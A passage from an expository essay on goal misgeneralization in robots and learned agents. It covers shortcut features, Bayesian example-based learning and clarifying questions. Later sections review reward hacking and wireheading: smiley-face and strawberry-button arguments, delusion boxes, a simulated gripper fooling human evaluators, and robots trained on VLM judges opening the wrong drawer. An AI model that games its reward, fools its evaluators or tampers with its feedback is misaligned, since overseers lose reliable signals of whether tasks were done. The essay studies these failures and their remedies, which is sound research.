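| SmolVLA | 0% ± 0 | 10% ± 1 |
| SmolVLA without its robot pretraining | 17% ± 28 | 4% ± 5 |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 45% ± 26 | 4% ± 6 |
| π0 | 99% ± 1 | 0% ± 0 |
| π0.5 | 100% ± 0 | 0% ± 0 |

Neither size nor general ability explains these results. SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5, and a version of it built on Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark scores among the vision-language models evaluated, took many shortcuts and seldom succeeded. SmolVLA itself took no shortcuts, but this is less impressive because it also failed to complete the right task in most trials. It was also one of the models that returned to the scene's original place in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so resistance to one misleading feature doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

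For π0 and π0.5, the choice of feature hardly varied between seeds. For SmolVLA without its robot pretraining, the shortcut rate had a mean of 17% and a standard deviation of 28 percentage points over three seeds. These figures imply that one robot took the shortcut about half the time and the other two almost never did. Someone who had trained only one of those two would have thought the training recipe was safe.

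Gerigk and colleagues also ran a test on a real two-armed robot. In training, a green cup always went to the right and a purple cup to the left. When they swapped the colours, SmolVLA took no shortcuts, while the version with the older vision-language model took them in 17.5% of trials. When a blue towel in the background had also appeared with the purple cup in training, the rates were 27.5% and 100%, respectively. Models relied overwhelmingly on colour in the simple images of Scimeca and colleagues, but here colour alone had little influence. Gerigk and colleagues trained only one seed per condition, so the difference between the two models could be partly luck.

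### Checking one robot before it acts

A builder who already has a trained robot doesn't need a law about all seeds. Gerigk and colleagues propose a check, the *action margin*, that examines the network without moving the arm. They show it an image from one task with the instruction from the other, and take the internal code h from which it computes its movement. They compare h with two average codes from normal training pairs: c_task, which shares the instruction, and c_cue, which shares the camera angle. The margin is

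m = ( ‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖ ) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

The margin is −1 if the code matches the instructed task exactly and +1 if it matches the task that goes with the camera angle. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, ranking the robots by margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their actual shortcut rates (rank correlation 0.83).

This is the most useful kind of prediction for somebody with one robot to deploy, because it takes that robot's seed into account. But the builder must first name the two competing features. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained one agent that learned to reach a red line, and when they offered it a blue line and a green one, it competently went to the blue one. A builder who had compared only "red" with "line" would have had no reason to check for a preference between blue and green.

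## Whether more examples or questions remove the ambiguity

A builder who can't predict which feature a robot will follow can try giving it more information. The user can box several mugs instead of one, or also mark things she doesn't want, and the robot can ask her what she meant. These methods work well for ruling out some interpretations of the red box but have no effect on others.

### Why three yellow mugs suggest "yellow mug"

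Suppose the user boxes three yellow mugs instead of one. The boxes still fit "yellow mug", "any mug" and "any object", but most people would now be more confident that she wants yellow ones. Xu and Tenenbaum's *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007) explains this kind of inference for words. Somebody who hears a stranger call a Dalmatian a "fep" might take the word to mean "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". If the next three feps are also Dalmatians, "dog" looks unlikely, because it would be a suspicious coincidence for four dogs picked at random all to be Dalmatians.

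In their model, the learner starts with a *prior* p(h), which is how plausible each reading h is before any examples. The learner then multiplies it by the *likelihood*, which is how probable the n examples X would be if h were correct:

p(h | X) ∝ p(h) · p(X | h), with p(X | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

if every example belongs to the class h, and 0 otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this likelihood formula the *size principle*. It follows from assuming that somebody picks each example at random from the class that the word names. If the class has 12 members, each has a 1/12 chance of coming up.

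In a kitchen with 36 objects, 12 are mugs, and 4 of the mugs are yellow. If the three readings have equal priors, one boxed yellow mug has a likelihood of 1/4 if the goal is yellow mugs, 1/12 if it is any mug, and 1/36 if it is any object, so the odds are 9:3:1. After three yellow mugs, the odds are 729:27:1.

| Reading | Size of class | After one yellow mug | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
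| Yellow mug | 4 | 69% | 89% | 96% |
| Any mug | 12 | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| Any object | 36 | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |

If the third box is round a blue mug instead, "yellow mug" drops to zero and "any mug" rises to about 96%.

The same arithmetic applies to "that individual mug", a class with one member. If this reading starts with the same probability as the other three, a single box raises it to 73%. A second box around a different mug rules it out, which drawing the first box more carefully could not do.

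### When more boxes don't help

Now suppose that all 12 mugs in the kitchen are yellow. "Mug" and "yellow mug" then pick out the same 12 objects, so after n examples

odds of "mug" against "yellow mug" = prior odds × (12/12)ⁿ = prior odds.

A thousand boxes don't change the odds between the two readings. If somebody buys a blue mug next year, the readings will require different behaviour, but the robot will have no evidence about which was meant. These features are tied, and the size principle explains precisely why more of the same data doesn't separate them.

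A learner whose model includes blue mugs can do even worse. If it assumes that the user picked her examples from all the mugs in the world, twelve yellow ones look like overwhelming evidence that she wants yellow, even though she had only yellow mugs to box. Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge that the principle is only as rational as the assumption about sampling. It also matters who picks the examples. If the robot holds up objects at random and the user says yes or no, every reading that includes a yellow mug predicts a yes to it with certainty, so repeated yeses to yellow mugs don't favour the narrowest reading.

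The result also depends heavily on the prior, because the size principle explains how to choose among sensible readings but does not supply them. There are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible classes of 36 objects. One contains exactly the three mugs that the user boxed, and its likelihood is (1/3)³ = 1/27, which is higher than the 1/64 for the four yellow mugs. With equal priors on every possible class, the learner would therefore conclude that the user wants only those three mugs. Xu and Tenenbaum avoid this by giving almost all classes a prior of zero, including a version of Goodman's puzzle in which "dog" covers dogs until next Monday and cats afterwards. Their learner considers only classes in a tree of nested categories, which they built from people's judgements of similarity.

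### Whether people narrow their guesses

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the prediction on 22 students, who helped a puppet that spoke another language pick out objects from 24 photographs. After seeing one example, such as a Dalmatian, the students chose 76% of the objects that matched it only more broadly, such as other breeds of dog. After seeing three Dalmatians, they chose 16% of the other breeds. After seeing three dogs of different breeds, they chose 91%, so they had not simply become more cautious with practice.

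Others have disputed how general this effect is. In 2011, Spencer and colleagues showed the examples one at a time, as a child would usually see them, and the effect reversed. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 online participants each to find out why, and reproduced both results. The difference between one example and three was more than a standard deviation when they copied the original design (1.27 and 1.20 in two attempts), and −0.43 when they copied the later one. The result depended on the order of the trials. The effect was large when people saw the single Dalmatian first, even if the examples appeared one at a time, but it disappeared or reversed when they saw the three Dalmatians first.

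Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three Dalmatians treated the "single" one as the fourth. This fits the size principle well, but a new name should start a new count, and giving the fourth dog a different name made no difference. They think people may have paid little attention to the names, though the experiment didn't test this.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. *When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011) replicated the effect in children, but found it weaker in those who knew more about the categories. The effect disappeared when the new names were repeated with emphasis. In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, by Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell, adults met a new word in a series of separate situations. They mostly still thought it meant "dog" after three Dalmatians, and even after five. Wang and Trueswell's *Spotting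 Dalmatians* (2019) found the same preference in children, although some reached the narrower meaning when they heard "It's a kind of dog." One explanation they offer is that learners remember the meaning they guessed and not the set of examples, so they can't notice that every example was a Dalmatian.

People seem to narrow their guesses when they see several examples close together, but often don't when the examples are spread out. A robot that applied the size principle to every box its user had ever drawn would sometimes interpret her boxes more narrowly than she expects. If she has drawn a box around a yellow mug each morning for a week, she may be surprised when the robot refuses to bring a blue one.

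### SAM 3 and negative examples

Given a single box around an object, Meta's SAM 3 can look for every object of the same kind. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) keeps the earlier versions' use of boxes as a separate task, so a box round a dog can mean "that dog" or "any dog", depending on which task the software selects.

The user can also give negative examples by drawing boxes that mean "not this". A negative example can rule out a broad reading that positive examples can only make less likely. If the user boxes a yellow mug and SAM 3 also masks a lemon, a negative box around the lemon rules out "any yellow thing". The masks show the user at once how far the system has generalized, but they can reveal this mistake only if the picture contains a lemon.

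Carion and colleagues simulated a user who starts with a short phrase and adds one box at a time, either around an object that SAM 3 missed or around one that it wrongly included. Their score, out of 100, combines how well the model judges whether the object is present with how well it outlines each one. Three boxes raised the score by 21.6 points over the phrase alone. The result was 2 points better than when a simulated user perfectly corrected three individual masks, because SAM 3 applied each box's correction to similar objects too. The gains stopped after four boxes, when the remaining errors were mostly badly drawn masks, which more examples can't fix.

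A single box can be more informative than a noun. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs, SAM 3 scored 58.8 when given the name of an object in the picture, 76.8 when given a box around one instance, and 78.1 when given both. Some of this advantage arises because the box gives the location of one of the objects. The simulated users knew the right answer in advance, so these figures show how well SAM 3 learns from good corrections, but not how much of the improvement came from clarifying what the user meant and how much from helping SAM 3 find objects it had missed.

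SAM 3 requires all prompts to describe the same category, and its behaviour is undefined if they don't. A user who has typed "fish" therefore can't box a few tails to show that she wants only tails, and has to change the word instead. Examples can adjust the boundary of an established category, but switching from whole objects to their parts requires a new instruction.

Even with words, people disagree about what belongs in a class. Carion and colleagues mention "mouse", which can be an animal or a device, "large", which is a matter of opinion, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. For one part of their benchmark, they therefore had three people annotate every phrase, and they score the model against whichever annotation its answer matches best. The original Segment Anything similarly handled ambiguous clicks by allowing three masks. Using the best match avoids penalizing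 a reasonable reading, but a high score doesn't show that SAM 3 found the reading a particular user had in mind. By this measure, people scored 72.8 and SAM 3, given only words, scored 54.1.

Near misses also mattered in training. Carion and colleagues added *hard negatives*, which are phrases that seem to describe something in the image but don't. In a shorter training run, 30 of these per image raised the score from 28.3 to 43.0, with most of the gain coming from the first five. The quality of the outlines hardly changed, but SAM 3 got better at recognizing when a phrase doesn't apply, which it had learned poorly from positive examples alone.

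### Searching for the cases that matter

A designer who trains an agent in simulation can create as many situations as she likes, but may not know which ones would separate the intended goal from a rival. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, have a program look for them. Their method relies on *regret*, which is how far an agent's score in a level falls short of the best possible score there. For an agent with policy π in level θ,

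regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected score. While the agent learns, the program looks for levels with high regret and gives it more of those to practise on. The agent's aim is then to make its worst regret as small as possible, hence *minimax regret*.

Ordinary training aims for a high average score, which a rare failure barely affects. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a mouse looks for cheese that is in the top left corner of the maze in 99% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may well produce that mouse. But a program that searches for levels with high regret will find the other 1% and train the mouse on them repeatedly, until running to the corner no longer scores well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce the wrong goal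 whenever the levels that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough, whereas an agent that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is within ε of the best score under any mixture of the available levels.

They tested the idea in three kinds of maze, similar to those of Langosco and colleagues:

- **Cheese in the corner.** In distinguishing cases, the cheese is somewhere else.
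- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese normally sits on a dish, and in distinguishing cases the two are apart.
- **Keys and chests.** Training levels mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from zero to one in ten, with one in 100,000 as the smallest nonzero share. Ordinary training learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest mazes until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, though 1% was enough in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some needed much less. The most advanced one succeeded in all three mazes even at one in 100,000.

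That version used an algorithm that solved each maze to find the best possible score. Without such an algorithm, the program has to estimate the best score from the highest one the agent has achieved in that level. In the chest maze, the mouse rarely got a high score by luck in levels with few chests, so the program underestimated how much better the mouse could do, and one regret-based method performed worse than ordinary training. The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to find. When there were none, the search worked only if the program could create them by editing existing levels.

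For the mug robot, a program like this might find that a blue mug next to a lemon is a revealing scene, but only because the designer's reward already favours the mug there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and note that rewards are often unreliable in unusual cases. Their method makes the learner's choice of goal more dependable once somebody has decided which goal is right. It doesn't help a robot that has received a box work out whether its user wants mugs or yellow things.

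### Choosing examples that tell

A user who knows what she wants can look for informative examples herself. If she wants any mug, she should box a yellow one and a blue one. In the kitchen of 36 objects, these two boxes eliminate "yellow mug" and give "any mug" a probability of 90%. Picking three mugs at random would usually work too, but there is a 1 in 27 chance that all three would be yellow, in which case the robot would assign a 96% probability to the wrong reading.

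The robot can learn even more if it knows that the user chooses her examples helpfully. Suppose she boxes two yellow mugs. The size principle alone gives "yellow mug" a probability of 89%. But a helpful user who wanted any mug would have included a blue one, so the robot can be nearly certain that she wants yellow. In relevance theory, an audience likewise considers what else the communicator could have done.

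Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied two artificial agents, a teacher and a learner, in a simulated block-stacking task. The teacher described objects by their features, and its descriptions often fit more than one object. The learner needed less training when the teacher chose informative instructions and the learner reasoned about the teacher's preferences. This is encouraging, but two programs that the same researchers designed have a big advantage over a person and a robot.

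To choose examples that remove the ambiguity, the teacher must know what the learner might confuse. A person would think to draw a box around a blue mug as well as a yellow one, because people sort mugs by colour. Few people would guess that an agent trained to find yellow lines might be using only the green channel of the image, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, so few would choose an example to prevent it. A robot that assumes its user chose the examples carefully will also draw false conclusions if she just marked the two nearest mugs.

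### Noticing an ambiguity and resolving it

When the user hasn't supplied enough examples, the robot could ask a question. To do this well, it has to notice that an instruction is ambiguous and use the user's answer to find the right object, but a system can have either ability without the other.

Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, tested them separately. Their benchmark has 480 Japanese instructions to a robot, such as "take that mug", each with a photograph from the robot's viewpoint and an earlier conversation. Some instructions are ambiguous because of the scene, which may contain two mugs or several white objects. Others are ambiguous because of the wording, which may include an unexplained "it" or leave out the object, as Japanese allows. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL, the strongest model they tested.

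| Source of the ambiguity | Called the instruction ambiguous | Found the right object from the instruction | Found it with the conversation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects of the same kind | 33% | 55% | 62% |
| Several objects with the same attribute | 55% | 53% | 67% |
| Unexplained pronoun | 97% | 21% | 64% |
| Object left out | 100% | 24% | 85% |

With two mugs on the table, the model usually failed to detect the ambiguity, yet it found the right mug 55% of the time, about as often as guessing would. A builder who looked only at success rates would conclude that the model understands "the mug" much better than "it", even though the model detected almost every ambiguity caused by pronouns and omissions. For those instructions, the conversation helped a great deal. When the researchers replaced it with irrelevant talk or polite acknowledgements, nearly all of the benefit disappeared,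 so the model was using the content. About a quarter of the ambiguous instructions came with a conversation that didn't settle them, so no model could have been expected to score 100% in the last column.

High rates of noticing can also be misleading. Another model in the same test, EvoVLM-JP, spotted every ambiguous instruction by calling all 480 ambiguous.

Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the same two kinds of bias on a larger scale in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*. They collected about 22,000 instructions for 703 scanned rooms and kept only those that three annotators unanimously judged clear or ambiguous. Some were deliberately tricky, such as "the chair by the window" in a room full of chairs. Without special training, ten existing models were right between 48% and 64% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering "ambiguous". LLaVA-NeXT-Video correctly classified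 98% of the clear instructions but only 3% of those with several matching objects, while the figures for LLaVA-Video were 21% and 90%.

The researchers' own system reached 66% by first finding every candidate and then asking a language model to judge the evidence. Without a step to recognize when two views showed the same object, accuracy fell to 59%, because one chair filmed from two sides looked like two chairs. Training on the benchmark helped much more, bringing the existing models to between 77% and 83% in rooms they hadn't seen, and the new system to 85%. These are mostly small models, and the best current ones would probably do better untrained. The gains suggest that the models could already detect most of what they needed but had never learned to stop when they found a second chair.

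Learning from conversations doesn't necessarily teach a model when to ask. Abrini and Chetouani (2026), in *CLUE*, point out that every example in a popular collection of clarifying dialogues contains at least one question. A model that imitates them will ask about "the red apple" even when there is only one. They therefore built a separate detector that looks at which parts of the image the model attends to while processing the instruction. If the image shows two apples and only one is red, the attention forms two peaks for "the apple" and one for "the red apple". A small network trained on these attention maps was right for 85% of the test images and 73% of a set of real photographs that it hadn't trained on.

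The other half of their system, which asks questions and locates the object, found the right object in 76% of cases, compared with 71% for an earlier system. In that test it received complete dialogues between people, including all the answers. The researchers didn't score the questions the system would have asked, or run the two halves together on the same task. So there is good evidence that such a system can often tell when to ask and can use an answer, but less evidence that it asks useful questions.

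### Which question to ask

The robot can ask its question with visual marks instead of words. In *Uncertain Pointer*, Tsai, Tacconi and colleagues (2026) designed 25 ways for augmented-reality glasses to mark all the objects a user might mean before she confirms one. Different colours or letters let her say which object she means, for example "the pink one", and fainter or stronger markings show how likely the system thinks each candidate is. The usual roles are reversed, since the machine draws the marks and the person interprets them.

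Colouring two mugs and asking the user to choose between them works if she wants one of them and the robot doesn't know which. All three tests of noticing involve this same problem, and a box round one mug would have solved it in most cases. But the box doesn't show whether the other mug would do just as well, and the robot can't find that out by asking her to choose.

A better question is whether she would accept an object that fits some of the possible goals but not others. After one boxed yellow mug in the kitchen of 36 objects, "yellow mug" has a 69% chance of being the goal, "any mug" 23% and "any object" 8%. If the robot asks whether a blue mug would do and she says no, only "yellow mug" is left. If it asks whether a stapler would do and she says no, "any mug" still has a 25% chance. The robot can also ask about things that aren't there, such as an imaginary blue mug in a kitchen where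 every mug is yellow. Her answer would separate "any mug" from "yellow mug", which even a thousand boxes drawn in that kitchen couldn't do.

Asking questions is very efficient when the robot already has a list of what might matter. In Vélez García and colleagues' scheme, one yes-or-no question per coordinate would identify which coordinates the user cares about. A photograph doesn't come with such a list. The robot can ask whether the blue mug's colour matters only if it has already thought of colour, and a sensible robot would not ask whether its user's wishes will change on Goodman's date t.

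## Whether the learner aims at the object or at its appearance

Suppose the user has drawn boxes around several mugs in images, answered the robot's questions and made clear that any mug will do. The robot could still take the goal to be a camera view that shows a mug, which a printed photograph held in front of the lens would also provide. Or it could take the goal to be the user's approval, which it has received whenever it brought a mug. Under either interpretation, the robot would bring a mug as long as it had no other way to get the view or the approval.

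### Smiling faces

A well-known dispute about this began when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed, in *Super-intelligent Machines*, that very intelligent machines should love all humans. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had produced it. Hibbard did see a danger that maximizing average happiness might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

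Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, objected in 2003 that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would meet the same standard. Hibbard (2003) quotes the objection in his answer, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky repeated it in a book chapter that he circulated in 2006 and published in 2008, part of which appears in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He asks whether a network trained to recognize smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a powerful enough AI might appear to work well throughout its development and then fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

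Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, because the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) added that anyone able to build such a machine could also give it better recognition of expressions than people have. He also complained that the chapter linked his idea to a US Army network that had failed to recognize tanks, when he had never proposed using that kind of network. (The story may not be true. In the usual version, the photographers took all the pictures of tanks on cloudy days, and the network learned to recognize the weather.)

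Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake about the tanks. The mistake looks stupid only when compared with what the programmers wanted. "The AI *is* the code," so it doesn't receive the code and check it against their intentions. Nobody gets the chance to label tiny smiling faces "not a smile" while the AI is too weak to make huge numbers of them, and by the time it can, it is too late to correct it.

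Hibbard was right that a capable AI could tell a smiley face from a human face. But a robot could also tell a mug from a printed photograph of one and still treat both as success. Recognizing a difference doesn't determine whether it matters, and neither do training pictures that show only real people. Yudkowsky's argument, however, shows only that such a network could treat smiley faces as success. Whether it would do so depends on its inductive bias and on what else it has learned. A model that has also read a great deal about people has much more information to draw on than the networks Hibbard and Yudkowsky were discussing.

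Hibbard had already revised his design in 2004. In the new version, the AI would keep learning to recognize happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognized would reinforce what it learned. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. The revision would let people correct some mistakes as they came up, but it also made their agreement the standard. An AI might find easier ways to produce agreement than making people happy.

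In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) eventually conceded a different error, which was that the AI would get more reward by changing people so that they were easier to satisfy. He considered the argument about smiley faces moot after that. The error he admitted is in one way harder to fix, because the altered people would really be satisfied and a more accurate detector would still register them as satisfied.

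### The strawberry and the button

Yudkowsky also put the problem in a more exact form. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* describes the task of asking an AI for a strawberry in a way that rules out a plastic one, and one of the open subproblems it lists is "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". In his example, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of the AI's camera. A second person watches, and presses a button when she sees a strawberry on the pedestal. Her button presses label the training examples, so each label comes at the end of a causal chain:

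strawberry on the pedestal → she sees it → she judges that it is a strawberry → she presses the button.

People want to point the learner at a strawberry on a pedestal, and they do this through labels from a person who presses a button when she judges that the strawberry is there. If she never makes a mistake, "a strawberry is on the pedestal", "she believes that a strawberry is on the pedestal" and "something presses the button" all fit the labels perfectly.

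If she does make mistakes, the readings further down the chain fit better. Suppose she labels 1,000 scenes, mistakes plastic strawberries for real ones in 20 of them, and once slips and presses the button for a scarf.

| Reading | Labels it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| A strawberry is on the pedestal | 21 |
| She believes that a strawberry is on the pedestal | 1 |
| Something presses the button | 0 |

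A reading about the button already covers strawberries, because she usually presses it in response to them. It also covers the plastic and the banana peel. A reading about strawberries can't cover anything that happens later in the chain.

A preference for simple explanations might still favour the strawberry. To keep the strawberry reading, a learner has to record which 21 of the 1,000 labels are exceptions, which takes about 144 bits. It would switch to the button only if the button reading took fewer than 144 extra bits to describe. Describing human perception from scratch would take far more, but a system that already has a good model of people might need only a short addition to refer to it. The strawberry's advantage could therefore shrink as the system learns more about its users.

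Testing an interpretation of the goal by experiment can make the problem worse. If the AI puts a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal, the person presses the button, and the result counts in favour of "looks like a strawberry". If the AI presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, the label is again positive, which counts in favour of "the button is pressed". The result of any such test depends on the last step in the chain of causes that produces the label, here the button press. Giving a third person an override button would only add another step.

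Yudkowsky suggests several remedies:

- **Conservatism.** The AI would choose plans as similar as possible to the ones that people labelled as successes. If they always bought the strawberry at a supermarket, it would buy the same brand at the same supermarket. This makes a plastic strawberry unlikely, but it also rules out many perfectly good ways of getting a real one.
- **Asking.** The AI would ask whether people meant strawberries or things that make them think of strawberries. It would have to do so in words, or with a description detailed enough to reveal the plastic, because a real trial would fool them. A sufficiently advanced AI could also interfere with the very channel that was supposed to tell it what people meant.
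- **Restricting what it learns.** The designers would require a simple, direct relation between the object and the label, with no model of the person in between. But the AI might then learn some very complicated property of the object which amounts to "would fool her".

For the third remedy, designers might limit the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it, or watch for signs that the concept was starting to include facts about the person. Yudkowsky doesn't regard the problem as hopeless, and he proposes small experiments in which a simulated labeller makes regular mistakes and the AI gets a chance to press the button.

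A commenter on the Arbital page objects that it's hard to discuss the issue clearly without saying what a goal or a concept is. According to the reply, a concept sorts states of the world into positive and negative cases, and a goal concept picks out the states the AI tries to bring about. This account works well for a planner with an explicit test of success. According to the same reply, though, a separable goal is harder to identify in a neural network trained by reinforcement.

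### Goals about a model of the world

Hibbard later offered his own way to keep an AI's goal on the object. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) begins with a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau, the *delusion box*, which is a device that an agent can use to change its own observations. If the environment sends the observation oₑ, the agent receives d(oₑ), where the agent chooses the function d. A printed photograph placed under the lens is a simple example of a delusion box.

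Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that earns reward for what it observes will use the box. Suppose the reward is always 1 with the box and averages r without it, and let P be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that such a box exists. Then

value of using the box ≥ P, and value of not using it ≤ rP + (1 − P),

so the box is certainly better once P > 1/(2 − r). An agent that averages 0.8 by honest work will therefore prefer the box once it is more than 83% sure of it, and exploring can make it that sure.

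In Hibbard's design, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then computes how good things are from the states of the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, model) · u(h, z),

where h is the history of what it has done and seen, and z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and a film on television wouldn't change his mind about how they are. A robot designed like this would gain nothing by holding up a photograph, because its model would include the fact that it had just put a photograph under the lens.

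Hibbard's approach is a real improvement on rewarding the camera view, but the designer has to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the specification must later match something in that model. The specification can include images, but this raises the pointers problem again, because a picture of a mug has to identify one part of the model, and a good model contains mugs, views of mugs and people who approve of mugs. Hibbard supports the approach with two worked examples rather than a general proof, and says that it won't work in arbitrary environments.

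A goal about the state of the world helps only if it concerns the right part of that state. An agent's delusion is itself part of the state, so a function of the state can reward the delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which the function takes the reward signal after the delusion has altered it. The agent then gets the highest possible score in states where its delusion fixes that signal at 1.

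### A gripper in front of the camera

The first cases researchers observed were much more modest than a galaxy of smiling faces. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chooses the one closer to the goal. The program finds a reward function that explains these choices, trains the agent on it, and asks the person to compare the pairs it is most uncertain about. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices.

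The method failed with a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot held its gripper between the camera and the object, so evaluators watching on screen thought it was grasping the object. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge.

The feedback here was faulty because people approved of what they saw. The robot only had to find that a gripper in that part of the picture earned a high score, which required no model of its evaluators. The white lines added as a repair made it harder to win approval without grasping the object, but they didn't change the agent's objective. The agent still earned reward for whatever the evaluators were predicted to prefer.

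### When a model is the judge

Watching every attempt takes a lot of time, so many researchers now let a vision-language model decide whether a robot has succeeded. They usually treat its verdicts as true when using them to reward robots, select training data and rank policies. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would score 0.5.

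The judges did best when they could tell the outcome by seeing which object had moved. On one set of recordings, the best judge scored 0.95. On a set of assembly tasks, where success often depended on physical contact, none scored above 0.60. A peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that has gone in, and a closed gripper can look as if it is touching something when it isn't, an ambiguity close to the one that fooled people in 2017.

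Navasardyan and colleagues also found that the judges tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear, although they traced the reasoning behind this in only one model. More reasoning didn't help, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. The best judge's score rose slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797, when a model first drew a rectangle around the region needed to decide and the judge saw only that region. This corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. Stronger models may well do better, but a single camera view sometimes doesn't show whether two things are touching.

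A judge can mistake the appearance of success for success. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave full marks to an attempt to move a toy monkey onto a towel, although the attempt ended with the monkey held above the towel. In another case, it gave two points out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes a test with 20 images of a tap-opening task. In half of them, the arm was in nearly the same pose as in a successful attempt but hadn't touched the tap. Showing the judge pictures of the start and of a successful result made it substantially more accurate.

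A judge's random errors might cancel out over thousands of attempts, so a judge that makes mistakes isn't necessarily harmful. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, therefore trained robots on a judge's verdicts and recorded what the robots then did. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The judge was Robometer, a network that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of an attempt. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened.

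With Robometer, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate at which the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. With the simulator's record, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real robot, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Training signal | Success | Wrong drawer |
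|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A developer could easily miss this, because success went up and Robometer seemed accurate. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gives the success the higher score 85% of the time. But if the robot opened the wrong drawer in the failed attempt, the figure is 54%, barely better than chance. Most failures involve little progress of any kind and are easy to recognize, which keeps the overall figure high.

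The effect follows from how this kind of training works. Under an idealized version of it, the probability of each attempt τ changes from π₀(τ) to

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β),

where r is the judge's score and a smaller β means stronger training. With light training, any outcome whose average score is above the overall average becomes more common. At the start, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so other failures must have averaged about 0.18. If we treat every attempt as scoring exactly the average for its type and set β to 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. That is a crude calculation, but the measured rates after training were similar, at about 27% and 25%.

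By the same reasoning, developers can check for problems before training by scoring the starting policy's attempts and seeing whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it competes with. Luo and colleagues made seven of their nine predictions before training, and all nine were correct. In a task where a robot had to stack a red cube, they correctly predicted which one of three arrangements would lead training to make the robot stack the wrong cube more often. In that arrangement, the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%.

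These robots actually opened a drawer, but Robometer had trouble distinguishing which drawer the instruction meant. When the instruction named the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. A policy could have learned "open a drawer" without any information about Robometer, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy was aiming for high scores. It does show that training followed Robometer's scores when they conflicted with the user's goal.

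The repair in the last row of the table changes the picture given to Robometer, which scores attempts only by how things look. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position and redraws the scene. Opening the wrong drawer then earns nothing, because the new picture shows it back where it started. Redrawing the scene without moving anything back didn't help. The method needs no human labels, but it does need a simulator that tracks where everything is and which drawer the instruction refers to.

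### What feedback can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that even a judge who makes no mistakes during training can't guarantee a solution to the problem. They consider systems that answer questions about things their developers can't observe. An *honest* system gives the answer most probable according to its own model of the world, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer the evaluator would consider correct.

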